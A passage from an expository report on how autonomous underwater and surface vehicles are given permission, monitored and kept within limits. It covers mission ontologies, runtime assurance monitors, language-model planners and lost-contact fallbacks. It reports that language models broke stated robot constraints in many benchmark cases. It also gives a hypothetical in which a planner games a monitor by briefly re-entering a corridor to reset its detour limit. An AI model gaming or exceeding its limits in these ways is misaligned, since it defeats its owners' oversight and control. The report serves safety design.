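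People then attach constraints to the goals. The 2017 paper's examples are no-fly zones, time limits and steps that need permission first.

The last check before simulation uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they can be related. This one covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. One rule requires every mission to start with exactly one goal. Software checks the order against the rules for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Planners can also run queries, for example to list where each goal leads.

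Two of the rules tie permission to capability. A vehicle may perform a mission only if it can achieve every goal, and only if it can recognise every constraint that applies. Brutzman's slides mark both rules as impossible to express in description logic, the logic on which the ontology is based. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless lists the first check among the things the framework can do. A separate program could easily make either comparison. The larger problem is the input, which would be a person's statement that the vehicle "can" do something, with no environment or failure rate attached. If that statement is wrong, the vehicle will fail even though the order passed every check.

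The 2022 paper also explicitly excludes from its model the meaning of each constraint and the conditions that count as success or failure. Developers have to describe those conditions separately in text and diagrams. The method assumes that a robot understands its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to break a rule, and that the mission's author has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities. The group can therefore prove only that a vehicle that reports correctly on what is happening will follow the branch a human approved.

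### What the group tested

The 2020 study applied the method to four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat over the horizon, protecting a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to false signals that make a hospital ship look like a warship. The researchers drew each mission as a flow diagram, wrote it in AVCL, converted it for the ontology and laid it out in a simulator. For the sailor-overboard mission, which has eight phases, they also ran an interactive version that a person could step through.

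The hospital ship scenario has two versions. In one, the defending robots react at once and attack the ship. In the other, they hold back because they must first identify the ship and get a human's authorisation. The comparison makes the purpose of the extra conditions clear, but the outcomes differ because of how the researchers wrote the two orders, so it is not evidence that a real vehicle would identify the ship correctly.

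Brutzman and colleagues left field experiments and automatic testing of every branch in every mission for future work. They also had yet to write all the stopping conditions, such as low power or a missed deadline, precisely into the orders. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, an undated project page, demonstrates the work through simulation playback and mentions no trial at sea. A project summary from the school, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describes field experimentation as something the team is building towards. Phoenix and Aries went to sea with the older designs, which lacked the constraints. There is good evidence that people can write and check orders of this kind, but little about how vehicles carry them out in real water.

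### An order for a cable inspection

In a civilian example, a company sends an AUV to inspect 30 km of its seabed cable, starting at 08:00. The AUV must stay within 50 metres either side of the charted line, though its sonar covers a wider strip. The company's survey permit extends to 150 metres either side. The person writing the order knows that an anchor can drag a cable sideways, so damage may turn up outside the corridor, and that nobody will be in contact to approve a detour. The order reads as follows.

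| What the AUV must confirm | What it may do |
|---|---|
| It is inside the corridor | Follow the cable 5 m above the seabed, recording sonar and photographs |
| Possible damage inside the corridor | Make up to two more passes |
| Possible damage outside the corridor but within 150 m of the line, allowing for position error; battery above 40 percent | Leave the corridor for up to 20 minutes, photograph the damage from 5 m away and return; at most three times in the dive |
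| Possible damage beyond 150 m, or at a distance it cannot confirm | Save the sonar image and position, and continue along the cable |
| Anything else | Return to the corridor and go to the recovery point |
| The time is 18:00 | Stop inspecting and go to the recovery point |

The AUV may never touch the cable or the seabed, or go more than 150 metres from the line. The recovery point is at the far end of the cable, inside the corridor. The permission to go there does not expire, because otherwise the AUV would have no permitted action left at 18:00.

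Suppose that at 14:00 the sonar shows a sharp bend in the cable 80 metres from the charted line. The AUV's position error is 6 metres, so the bend is at most 86 metres away, and the battery is at 62 percent. Every condition in the third row holds, so the AUV leaves the corridor, photographs the bend and returns. The company learns where to send a repair ship without paying for a second survey.

On another dive, the bend is 145 metres from the line and the position error is 8 metres. The bend is probably inside the permitted area, but it could be 153 metres away. The AUV can't confirm that the bend is within the limit, so it treats the condition as false, saves the sonar image and continues. The company may have to pay for another visit, but that seems fair here because it has no right to survey beyond 150 metres.

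The author did not foresee the third situation. The bend is again 80 metres from the line, at 14:00, with the battery at 62 percent. This time a trawler caused the damage, and its torn net is still hanging from the cable. The twine is too thin for the sonar to detect. Every condition holds, as in the first situation, so the AUV follows its order and approaches to 5 metres, where the net fouls its propeller and leaves it stuck on the seabed.

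The last row of the table gave no protection here, because it covers only situations that match none of the other rows, and this one matched the third row perfectly. Refraining by default stops a vehicle from doing things that nobody thought to allow, but it doesn't stop an allowed action in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

The table also contains a simpler mistake. If the AUV finds possible damage 80 metres away with its battery at 35 percent, neither the third row nor the fourth applies. The "anything else" row then makes it abandon the survey, although it could have saved the image and carried on. A program could find this gap before launch by trying every combination of distance, battery charge and detours already used. It could not find the problem with the net, because the order doesn't mention nets. Formal checking of the kind the Ethical Control group proposes would be well worth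 having for gaps between the rows, but it would not help with hazards that the order leaves out.

Once someone has thought of nets, the author can rewrite the order. A condition that the water be clear of nets would be useless if the sonar can't detect them. Photographing from 20 metres would be safer, but the pictures might show nothing in murky water. The company could also accept the risk. If a second visit costs $60,000 and the AUV is worth $2 million, the detour is worth permitting as long as the chance of losing the vehicle on it is below 3 percent. That chance depends on how often broken cables have nets on them, which the company would have to find out.

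This order does not fit easily into the Ethical Control vocabulary, because none of Brutzman's twelve goals is to follow or inspect something. The nearest is "search", defined as looking for lost or unlocated objects or persons, but the chart already shows where most of the cable is. According to the slides, the group foresees more goal types, which a civilian user would need.

### What shared standards carry

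Vehicles from different makers need common message formats before one control station can direct them all. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) is a set of standard interfaces for uncrewed surface and underwater vehicles. NATO's STANAG 4817 is a standardisation agreement on controlling uncrewed vehicles of different types and nationalities through a common system.

A valid message in such a format can task a vehicle without being a complete permission. The two are easy to confuse because a tasking message must state most of the terms of a permission: which vehicle, what to do, where and when. It may also include limits, such as an area to avoid, as settings for the task. But two control systems can work together without exchanging any record of who had the authority to allow the task, or what the vehicle should do in a case that the task doesn't cover.

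The early plans for UMAA fit this description. Brutzman's list of the topics of interest in 2019 includes situational awareness, sensors, communications, manoeuvring and onboard computing, but not authority to act as a separate topic. In 2020 Brutzman and colleagues recommended adding Ethical Control to the architecture, which suggests they did not think the architecture already did what Ethical Control does. These plans are several years old, and the list shows only what the Navy set out to standardise, so later versions may be able to express more.

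STANAG 4817 is also a standard for control, so it is safer to use both standards to send tasks and to put permission in a separate order. For example, a Portuguese control station could send a Norwegian AUV a message directing it to survey a stretch of seabed. Every field in the message could be correct, and the AUV could process it, even though Norway had never agreed to let its vehicle work there.

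The Ethical Control group has a proposal that would help when the person who gave permission is absent. Each order would carry a digital signature so the vehicle could verify who issued it, and ships would keep a tamper-resistant log of every order and reply. The 2020 study leaves testing this with real robots to later work. Signatures also wouldn't solve the problem of outdated orders, because a signature remains valid after the reasons for the order no longer apply.

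### Stale facts and vague words

An order is based on what its author believed when writing it. While the AUV is under water, a navy might close the area for an exercise, or a ship might sink across the cable route. Suppose a change serious enough to make the author withdraw the order happens at random, once every 30 days on average. The earlier formula for random faults, with 30 days in place of 1,000 hours, gives a 1.4 percent chance that the order goes out of date during the ten-hour cable dive, and a 41 percent chance during a 16-day mission, the length of Envoy's submerged voyage. An expiry limits how long a vehicle can act on outdated information, but a one-day expiry would end a 16-day mission on its second day.

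The author can avoid this by giving each permission its own expiry. The AUV might be permitted to travel for the whole 16 days, because crossing deep water seldom depends on recent news, but to enter a busy strait only within 24 hours of its last contact. After that, it would have to surface and renew the permission before entering. The owner of a vehicle that must stay hidden will be tempted to set long expiries, which increase the risk that the vehicle acts on outdated information.

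Vague words are harder to deal with. In the sailor-overboard mission, Brutzman describes the robot's decision step as "avoid interference". A helicopter crew would know roughly what that meant, but a vehicle needs a distance, and any fixed distance will be too large in some rescues and too small in others.

The cable order also has a vague term, "possible damage", and what counts as possible damage depends on the AUV's recognition software. Imagine that the sonar picks up 100 objects outside the corridor during the dive, one of which is a real break. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will produce about five false alarms and at most one correct one. The order allows only three detours, so the AUV could use them all on rocks before it reached the break. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce needless detours but make the software more likely to miss the damage. Whoever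 sets that threshold decides how often the AUV leaves its corridor, and that person may well be an engineer who has never seen the order.

Brutzman and colleagues reject machine learning for following rules of engagement and other ethical requirements, because its conclusions are too hard to predict. They accept it, with care, for classifying what the sensors detect. This division is sensible, but following the rules still depends on a classifier whose output is hard to predict. If an order forbids the vehicle from approaching anything except damaged cable, the vehicle will still approach a rock that its classifier mislabels as damaged cable.

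Defenders of advance authorisation can reply that nobody should use it for open-ended missions. When the mission is narrow, the place is known and few kinds of action are possible, the order's author has much less to foresee and can replace most vague words with measurements. Expiry and a default of not acting then limit the damage from anything the author missed. This reply works well for the cable inspection, because the company would probably lose a vehicle at worst and could improve the order after every dive.

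Permission written before departure works less well where doing nothing is dangerous. In the lifeboat scenario, the vehicle's job is to stay with survivors and report their position until help comes. If it met a situation its order didn't cover and went home, rescuers might lose track of the lifeboat. A better order would make staying the default and list the few reasons for leaving, such as low fuel, which the Ethical Control group included.

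Not every mission can be narrow. The vehicles that most need advance permission are those that stay out of contact longest, and over weeks at sea they will meet more situations that the people writing their orders did not expect. Splitting a long mission into short orders helps only if the vehicle can receive the next order during the mission. Otherwise, planners have to write all the orders before departure, including those for places the vehicle will not reach for another two weeks.

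## Keeping the vehicle inside its permission

An order limits a vehicle only if the software on board follows it. The planning software on an AUV may be too complicated to test in every situation, and some of it learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers usually cannot prove that such software will always keep the vehicle within a depth limit, but they can add a second, much simpler program that takes over when the first is about to break the limit.

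### The Simplex design

Engineers call this runtime assurance, because the checking continues while the vehicle operates. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The main controller is the complex software that does the job.
- The runtime monitor is a simple program that repeatedly compares the vehicle's state with its limits.
- The backup controller does one simple thing, such as levelling off, and engineers can test it thoroughly.
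- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over.

The design is decades old, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for supervising controllers that learn.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-documented success from aviation. In May 2016, an F-16 student passed out in a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller in this case was a human, and the instructor's radio link worked but did not help the student recover.

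The switching rule is the hardest part to get right, because a vehicle can be inside a limit and already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still keep the vehicle inside the limit if it started now. For a vehicle approaching a limit at speed v, with a delay t before the backup takes effect and a deceleration a after that, the distance needed is

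s = vt + v²/(2a)

A monitor has to trigger the backup before an AUV reaches its depth limit, because the vehicle keeps sinking while it slows down. Suppose an AUV is permitted to dive to 300 metres, and its backup takes 5 seconds to act and then slows the descent by 0.05 metres per second every second. If the AUV is sinking at 1 metre per second, it needs 15 metres to stop, so the backup has to start by 285 metres. At 2 metres per second, it needs 50 metres, so the backup has to start by 250 metres.

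Some systems adjust the main controller's commands instead of replacing them. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) does this for surface vessels with a control barrier function, which restricts the thruster commands to those that keep the boat in a safe state. If h is the distance to the limit, a simple version of the rule is

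dh/dt ≥ −kh

With k, the ratio of maximum approach speed to distance, set at 0.1 per second, a boat 50 metres from a boundary may approach it at up to 5 metres per second, but at 10 metres the limit is 1 metre per second. The boat slows smoothly, and the main controller still handles everything else.

Either way, the safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, so engineers do not have to repeat it after each update to the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that, even with runtime assurance, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

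Runtime assurance also changes how much autonomy an owner can reasonably permit. In the earlier calculation of acceptable failure rates, c, the share of failures an operator catches in time, fell almost to zero when the vehicle went out of reach. A monitor travels with the vehicle, so the share it catches does not depend on a link. If a monitor caught nine failures in ten and the backup always saved the vehicle, then even with nobody watching, the owner in that example could accept a failure rate of 25 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

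### How uncertain position shrinks permission

A depth limit is easy to enforce because a pressure sensor measures depth directly. An area limit is harder to enforce because GPS does not work under water. An AUV instead estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with the distance it travels.

Suppose an AUV may travel along a corridor that extends 500 metres on each side of a line. Its position error is at most 0.5 percent of the distance travelled since its last fix. The monitor also has to reserve 45 metres for reaction and turning. At 5 knots, a ten-second delay uses about 26 metres of that and the turn uses the rest. After d metres, the AUV can stray from the line, by its own estimate, no farther than

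500 − 45 − 0.005d

| Distance since last fix | Possible position error | Safe margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 m | 455 m |
| 20 km | 100 m | 355 m |
| 50 km | 250 m | 205 m |
| 80 km | 400 m | 55 m |
| 91 km | 455 m | 0 m |

The margin reaches zero after 91 km, or just under ten hours. From then on, even an AUV whose estimated position is exactly on the line can no longer be guaranteed to turn back before the edge of the kilometre-wide corridor.

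The result depends heavily on whether "0.5 percent" is the maximum error or the standard deviation. If it is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the true error will exceed it about a third of the time. An owner who allows for three standard deviations has to plan for an error of 1.5 percent, and the margin then reaches zero after 30 km. The choice of how much risk of straying to accept can matter more than the width written in the permit.

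The AUV has to surface to get a new fix, and a current may push it off course on the way up. Floating up from 500 metres at half a metre per second takes 1,000 seconds, during which a current of 0.1 metres per second could carry it 100 metres sideways. It should therefore start its ascent while it still has 100 metres of margin, which means after 71 km. From 3,000 metres the same current could carry it 600 metres, so simply floating up as a backup could not be guaranteed to keep it inside the corridor, even straight after a fix.

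An owner can respond by asking for a wider corridor, powering the ascent or placing acoustic beacons on the seabed, but better navigation helps most. With an error of 0.1 percent, the margin in the original example would last 455 km, so the more capable vehicle could use more of its existing permission without the owner asking any authority to extend it.

### What engineers have built and proved

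*Morpheus* (2022) describes a working version of the idea on a small AUV. Before launch, the operator sets a minimum battery voltage and maximum values for depth, motor current and internal pressure. A manager program enforces these limits, and if the vehicle breaks one, the program switches it to a safe mode suited to that limit. The manager also leases control to the autonomy software for a fixed time and ends the mission when the lease runs out, much as the cable inspection order expired at 18:00.

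Predicting where the vehicle could go allows a more flexible limit. Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, ran more than 80 missions with a small USV on the Charles River, near MIT, and reported results from the last day of testing. Ten times a second, their software used the boat's recent motion to estimate the effect of wind, current and faults. It then calculated every position the boat could reach over a short period, and issued a safety certificate if none of them overlapped an unsafe area. To disturb the boat, the team simulated thruster failures, raised a sail and dropped a bucket on ropes behind it. Their adaptive controller cut position error by 45 to 81 percent compared with the boat's standard controller.

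The certificate is reliable only if the disturbance estimate is accurate and the disturbance changes within assumed bounds. The calculation also saved time by treating the boat as heading for a single waypoint and ignoring its collision-avoidance behaviour. Mahesh and colleagues suggest showing the results to a supervisor, but for a boat beyond reach, a failed certificate would have to trigger a backup directly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) requires runtime assurance in general to have a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm.

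Many existing monitors would not meet that requirement. In a survey of 34 developers, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) found that the most common responses to a violation were notifying a human operator (30 percent) and handing over control (20 percent). The NASA drone project in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) also alerts an operator, who can bring the aircraft back to a safe state. These responses are sensible when an operator is within reach, but they don't help a submerged AUV.

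Researchers have also tried to prove that safety software for marine vehicles works as intended. Much of this effort has gone into the Last Response Engine, which the company D-RisQ was developing for an AUV weighing less than 200 kg. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM*, modelled its use in an enclosed pond. The program sits between the autopilot and whatever is giving instructions, either a person or the navigation system, and has four modes:

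| Mode | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Operator control | Passes commands straight through |
| Main operating | Sets a speed of 1 m/s |
| High caution | Slows to 0.1 m/s near a fixed obstacle |
| Collision avoidance | Steers away from an obstacle on an unsafe course |

An AUV can enter the main mode only if it is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, more than 30 centimetres from any fixed obstacle and more than 7.5 metres from any moving one. The team used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the design never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state where it can do nothing further.

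That is a useful property, since a safety program that freezes can't protect the vehicle. But the proof would still hold if every distance in the design were wrong. The team had also not yet specified how the AUV would steer in collision avoidance mode. Once the danger has passed, the design sets the speed to zero, returns control to the operator and waits for instructions. That is reasonable in a pond, but in the open sea an operator may not be available to give them.

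Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, proved a property closer to safety for the same program on a survey boat. If the boat is heading for its waypoint in the main mode and an obstacle is near, the program switches to high caution and lowers the requested speed. They did not prove that the boat will slow down in time. Their model omits wind and drag, includes only fixed obstacles and again leaves the avoidance manoeuvre unspecified.

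Six years later, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) proved freedom from deadlock again, this time to show how a proof can support a structured safety argument. It used Isabelle because the design contains real numbers, so the model checker FDR can't be used directly. A model checker explores every state a system can reach, and with real numbers there are infinitely many.

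Simpler models avoid that problem. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024) models a pipeline inspection as a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of checks and actions that the software runs in order. The team translated the tree for a model checker, which tested it against rules such as "if the battery is low, the AUV must be holding station". If the tree can break a rule, the checker returns the sequence of events that leads to the violation, and the designer can correct the tree before launch. The team demonstrated the system in a simulated Portuguese marina. Because the model receives "battery low" as an input, the check cannot establish that the warning will come early enough.

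Some of this checking can happen during the mission. *GRAVITAS* (2019) ran a model-checking planner on the type of computer installed in a modified REMUS-100 AUV. The vehicle cruises at only 5.4 km/h, which leaves plenty of time to replan, but the paper still found model checking too demanding to do all the planning and kept it for critical high-level decisions. It also noted that the step from a high-level plan to rudder movements is hard to verify.

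A proof may no longer apply if its assumptions stop being true during a mission. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a monitor for this problem, using a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are still within the range for which the proof succeeded. An owner could use such a monitor to withdraw permission automatically when the evidence supporting it no longer applies, which few fixed limits can do.

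### What a monitor can measure

Depth, time, energy and area all suit a monitor because it can compare a number with a limit. Time is the easiest, since it needs only a clock. Energy is harder. The cable inspection order allowed detours when the battery was above 40 percent, regardless of how far the AUV still had to go, so the same reserve could be larger than necessary near the end of the cable and too small near the start. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a better check for cars, which tests whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. An AUV could use the same check before leaving its route.

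To apply a rule about wrecks, however, the monitor would need its own software to recognise a wreck on sonar. It would then be about as complex as the controller it checks, and could make the same mistakes. The owner can sometimes replace the rule with a measurable one, such as keeping 200 metres away from every charted wreck. That does not protect uncharted wrecks. Keeping 20 metres away from every object would protect them better, but then the AUV could not inspect anything closely.

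Distress at sea is even harder to recognize. A USV can detect a radio distress call, but a vessel whose radio has failed may be in just as much trouble. A distance or time limit can't distinguish a fishing boat that has stopped to haul its nets from one that is sinking.

The wording of a rule can also make it impossible to check. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out that no monitor can verify certain formal properties while a system is running. "After every dive, the AUV must eventually surface" is an example. A monitor can never confirm a violation, because a submerged AUV might still surface, and it can never confirm compliance, because the AUV might not surface after a later dive. If the rule sets a deadline, such as "The AUV must surface within six hours of diving", a monitor can check each dive with a clock.

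These gaps limit how far a monitor can justify wider permission. Suppose it catches nine in ten of the failures that break a measurable limit, but half of all harmful failures are mistakes of recognition or judgement that break no such limit. It then catches only 45 percent of harmful failures. In the earlier example, this raises the acceptable failure rate from 2.5 percent to about 4.5 percent, instead of the 25 percent that would be acceptable if the monitor caught nine in ten of all harmful failures.

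### Why an instruction is not a limit

A language model can interpret a rule about wrecks or distress without anyone converting it into a distance limit. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) takes this approach with "constitutions", safety rules in ordinary language that developers place in a robot model's prompt. They can cover far more situations than a list of measurements. But the same model interprets the rule and plans the action, so a single mistake can make both the interpretation and the plan wrong. A Simplex monitor blocks a forbidden command regardless of how the planner arrived at it.

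*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. One part of its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, pairs 164 images with limits on a particular robot body. For example, a model might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kg and then asked to point to the objects it may pick up. An answer counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. The models tested in September 2025, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude, broke the constraints in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

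The researchers generated the images to be difficult, and none of the tasks involved steering a boat, so these are not failure rates for a vehicle. The rates also fell when models had more time to reason. After training on just 200 examples, a robotics model had a lower rate than any of the major models. Across the whole benchmark, smaller and faster models generally did worse, which matters for an AUV that has to run its model on board.

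The scores are more than a year old, and current models probably do better. According to Eide and Holt, Google DeepMind introduced a successor test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026. The new test suggests that developers take the problem seriously, but its existence doesn't show how often newer models comply. Even a large improvement might not be enough for long missions. A planner that broke an instruction in 1 percent of independent decisions would have an 87 percent chance of doing so at least once in 200 decisions.

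Limits enforced outside the model also need careful and complete wording, because a capable planner could satisfy them without doing what the owner meant. Suppose a monitor allows an AUV to leave its corridor for 20 minutes at a time but does not count the trips. To finish a survey, the planner could return the vehicle to the corridor for a second and then send it out again. The monitor would record no violation, although the owner never meant to allow this.

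### Language models in underwater planning

The underwater system by Grimaldi and colleagues, which earlier illustrated how an AUV might ask for help, uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, to choose what the vehicle does. The model is given a knowledge graph that lists each vehicle's sensors, tools and available actions, and a taxonomy that lists what the vehicle may do with each kind of object. For instance, the vehicle may only observe a cone, but it may also touch or manipulate a box. The system checks whether the vehicle can carry out the mission, and the model then selects behaviour trees and switches between them as conditions change.

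In simulation, the full system scored 100 percent on both mission validation and the completeness of its behaviours. When the team removed the graph or the taxonomy, the model tended to invent things. The tables helped the model plan, but they are weaker as a check on its output, because the system that validates a mission includes the language model that plans it. Both the operator and the vehicle can edit the tables during a mission. This is useful when the vehicle meets a new kind of object, but it also lets the vehicle change the list of actions it is allowed to take.

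A small separate program could hold a fixed copy of the taxonomy and reject any command not in it. This would stop the model from touching an object labelled "cone", but the model could still touch a cone that the camera software had mislabelled "box". The team used the model through OpenAI's online service, which a submerged AUV cannot reach, so a deployed version would need a model small enough to run on board.

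Using AI before launch avoids both difficulties. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) uses AI to write controller code and formal methods to check it. One test case is the Last Response Engine, whose AI-generated controller came to 613 lines of Java. People and proof tools can reject the code while the vehicle is still ashore. A language model could also draft a mission order, which a checker would search for gaps and a person would approve. The vehicle would be less able to adapt at sea, but its owner would know what had been authorised.

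### Errors in the monitor

A runtime assurance monitor can also be wrong. If the main controller fails on one mission in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses one failure in 100, both fail on one mission in 100,000. But *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a safety filter using the planner's corrupted data can fail along with the planner. If a tenth of the controller's failures came from sensor faults that also kept the monitor from detecting them, the joint failure rate would be about 11 times higher. A second pressure sensor is a cheap remedy for depth limits, but a second, independent position estimate costs much more, so area limits are likely to remain weaker than depth limits.

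A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Based on flight tests, the designers made the system intervene only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery would become impossible.

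A false alarm may end an AUV's mission. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the vehicle is safe, from latched ones, which wait for a further condition. If that condition is a human reset, a vehicle out of contact cannot resume. With one false alarm every 100 hours on average, such a vehicle would have a 98 percent chance of stopping needlessly during a 400-hour voyage. An unlatched design would let it continue, but control might switch back and forth near a limit.

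Better switching rules can reduce needless interventions. One cause, according to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), is that these filters assess the main controller by what would happen if the backup took over. They may therefore interrupt a safe plan because the backup manoeuvre from that point looks unsafe. The gatekeeper method also varies when the switch happens, and in the review's comparison it let the main controller run safely for much longer.

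Sometimes the backup is dangerous. The AUV that Aubard and colleagues simulated makes an emergency ascent when it approaches a restricted zone, which could bring it up beneath a ship. Auto GCAS avoids some comparable problems by staying inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a system it depends on has failed. The pilot is then responsible for avoiding the ground. If an AUV's monitor fails, nobody can take over, so the designer has to choose in advance between continuing unprotected and starting the backup on unreliable data. In empty deep water, starting the backup is usually the better choice because a needless ascent may only waste a dive. Under ice or a busy shipping lane, a needless ascent could mean losing the vehicle or endangering other people.

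## What a vehicle may do when contact is lost

Losing contact under water is not usually an emergency. A Slocum glider is silent for 4 to 6 hours on every dive, and it could not dive if its software treated each silence as a fault. The vehicle has to distinguish routine silences from those that signal a problem. It then needs a fallback, which is the action it takes when it loses contact, meets a fault or reaches a limit. The right fallback depends on where the vehicle is.

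### Planned silence and unexpected loss

Silence is planned if the operator agreed to it before departure, and unexpected if a message was due and did not arrive. The vehicle receives no signal in either case, so it needs a schedule to tell them apart. The schedule gives a time and a channel for each contact and allows some extra minutes for bad weather or a slow ascent.

The operator has to follow the schedule as well. If the shore station transmits only when it has new instructions, an hour of silence could mean that nothing has changed or that the modem has flooded. A short message at every scheduled time removes the ambiguity. A vehicle that must stay hidden can listen for this message without transmitting, although the operator then learns nothing about the vehicle. Links can also fail in only one direction, so an AUV that receives its operator's messages clearly can't treat its own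 reports as delivered unless the operator confirms them.

One missed message proves little, because acoustic links often drop messages. Take an AUV whose hourly contact fails 20 percent of the time even when the equipment is sound. Before any miss, there is a 1 percent chance that its modem has broken for good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a broken modem after k misses in a row:

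0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ᵏ)

The chance that the modem has failed is 5 percent after one missed contact, 20 percent after two, 56 percent after three and 86 percent after four. This assumes that each miss is independent of the last. A storm can block several contacts in a row, so in rough weather the vehicle should wait for more misses before treating the modem as failed.

The vehicle can also look for the cause. An AUV can send a test ping and listen for the echo. A USV can check whether it still receives GPS, whether it can connect to a second satellite network and whether the background radio noise has jumped. If only one satellite service has failed, the likely cause is a faulty terminal or an outage at the provider, such as Starlink's in August 2025. If everything fails at once and the noise is high, someone may be jamming the boat. Jamming affects the choice of fallback because the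 boat may also have lost its position fix, which it needs to steer for home.

### Choosing a fallback

Surfacing is the natural choice for an AUV. It restores GPS and radio, and a vehicle that can drop a weight will float up even with a dead battery. Under sea ice, the vehicle cannot get either signal because the ice stops it from raising its antenna into the air. In a shipping lane, it comes up in front of ships, and Furgolle describes maritime drones as almost imperceptible to other sea users. Off a hostile coast, a vehicle that surfaces risks capture.

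Holding position gives the link time to recover. A USV can hold position with its engine, but many AUVs need forward speed to steer, so they have to circle. The vehicle must stop waiting while it still has the energy to reach safety. An AUV that has 3 kilowatt-hours left, needs 1.2 to reach its recovery point, and uses 150 watts while circling can wait at most 12 hours. In a strong current it would use more power and have to leave sooner. Holding is a bad choice in a narrow channel, where other vessels may have no room to pass, or on a fishing ground, where a trawl may catch the vehicle.

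A vehicle can return only if it has somewhere to go and can get there. A Redwing glider averages 0.4 metres per second, so a current of 0.5 metres per second will carry it downstream whichever way it points. The ship that launched a vehicle may have moved. The direct route home may cross a busy strait or another country's waters, and a covert vehicle may lead an observer to its ship. Jamming is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Laursen (2026) reports in *Comms and Control* on a June 2026 demonstration off Plymouth in which the software company Marine AI showed that a vessel could keep navigating after satellite positioning dropped out.

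Continuing the mission is right during planned silence and often after a lost link too. Abandoning a half-finished cable survey over one missed message achieves little. But continuing is wrong if the permission depended on contact, as with the busy strait that an AUV might enter only within 24 hours of its last message. It is also dangerous if the fault that disabled the modem is spreading, such as a leak that may soon reach the motor.

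Shutting down stops the vehicle from driving into anything, which is useful when the controller seems to have failed, but the vehicle can still drift into something. In a current of half a metre per second, a USV with its engine off travels 1.8 km in an hour and 43 km in a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or onto rocks. An AUV can settle on the seabed instead, if its hull can withstand the depth and someone knows where to look. In either case, the designer should keep the receiver and locator beacon running, along with the lights on a surface craft, because a complete shutdown makes the vehicle harder to avoid and to find.

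The safe choice changes along the route, so the person writing the order can set a fallback for each leg. For a civilian AUV that leaves harbour, crosses a shipping lane and surveys open water before going under the ice, the list of fallbacks might look like this.

| Leg | After an unexpected loss | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Leave the channel, surface and stop | Settle on the seabed with the beacon on |
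| Shipping lane | Stay deep, cross to the far side, then surface | Turn back at depth to the near side |
| Open water | Surface and call | Hold for up to 12 hours, then return |
| Under ice | Go back at depth to the last open water, then surface | Settle on the seabed with the beacon on |

The list is useful only if the vehicle can determine which leg it is on. An AUV whose position may be wrong by 400 metres should treat the shipping lane as 400 metres wider on each side. An AUV under ice has to turn back while it still has enough energy to get all the way back, so its order needs a point of no return as well as a fallback.

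### What lost vehicles have cost

Furgolle divides the risk of losing a drone into danger to other people at sea and capture by an adversary. In 2016, China seized a US Navy glider in the South China Sea with no reported loss of contact. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), the glider had finished a pre-programmed survey and was returning to its ship, USNS Bowditch. Cronk, in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, adds that the Bowditch was trying to recover the glider and a second vehicle when a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and seized the glider. A fallback that brings a vehicle back for pickup therefore still leaves it exposed to capture during recovery, even with a crew nearby.

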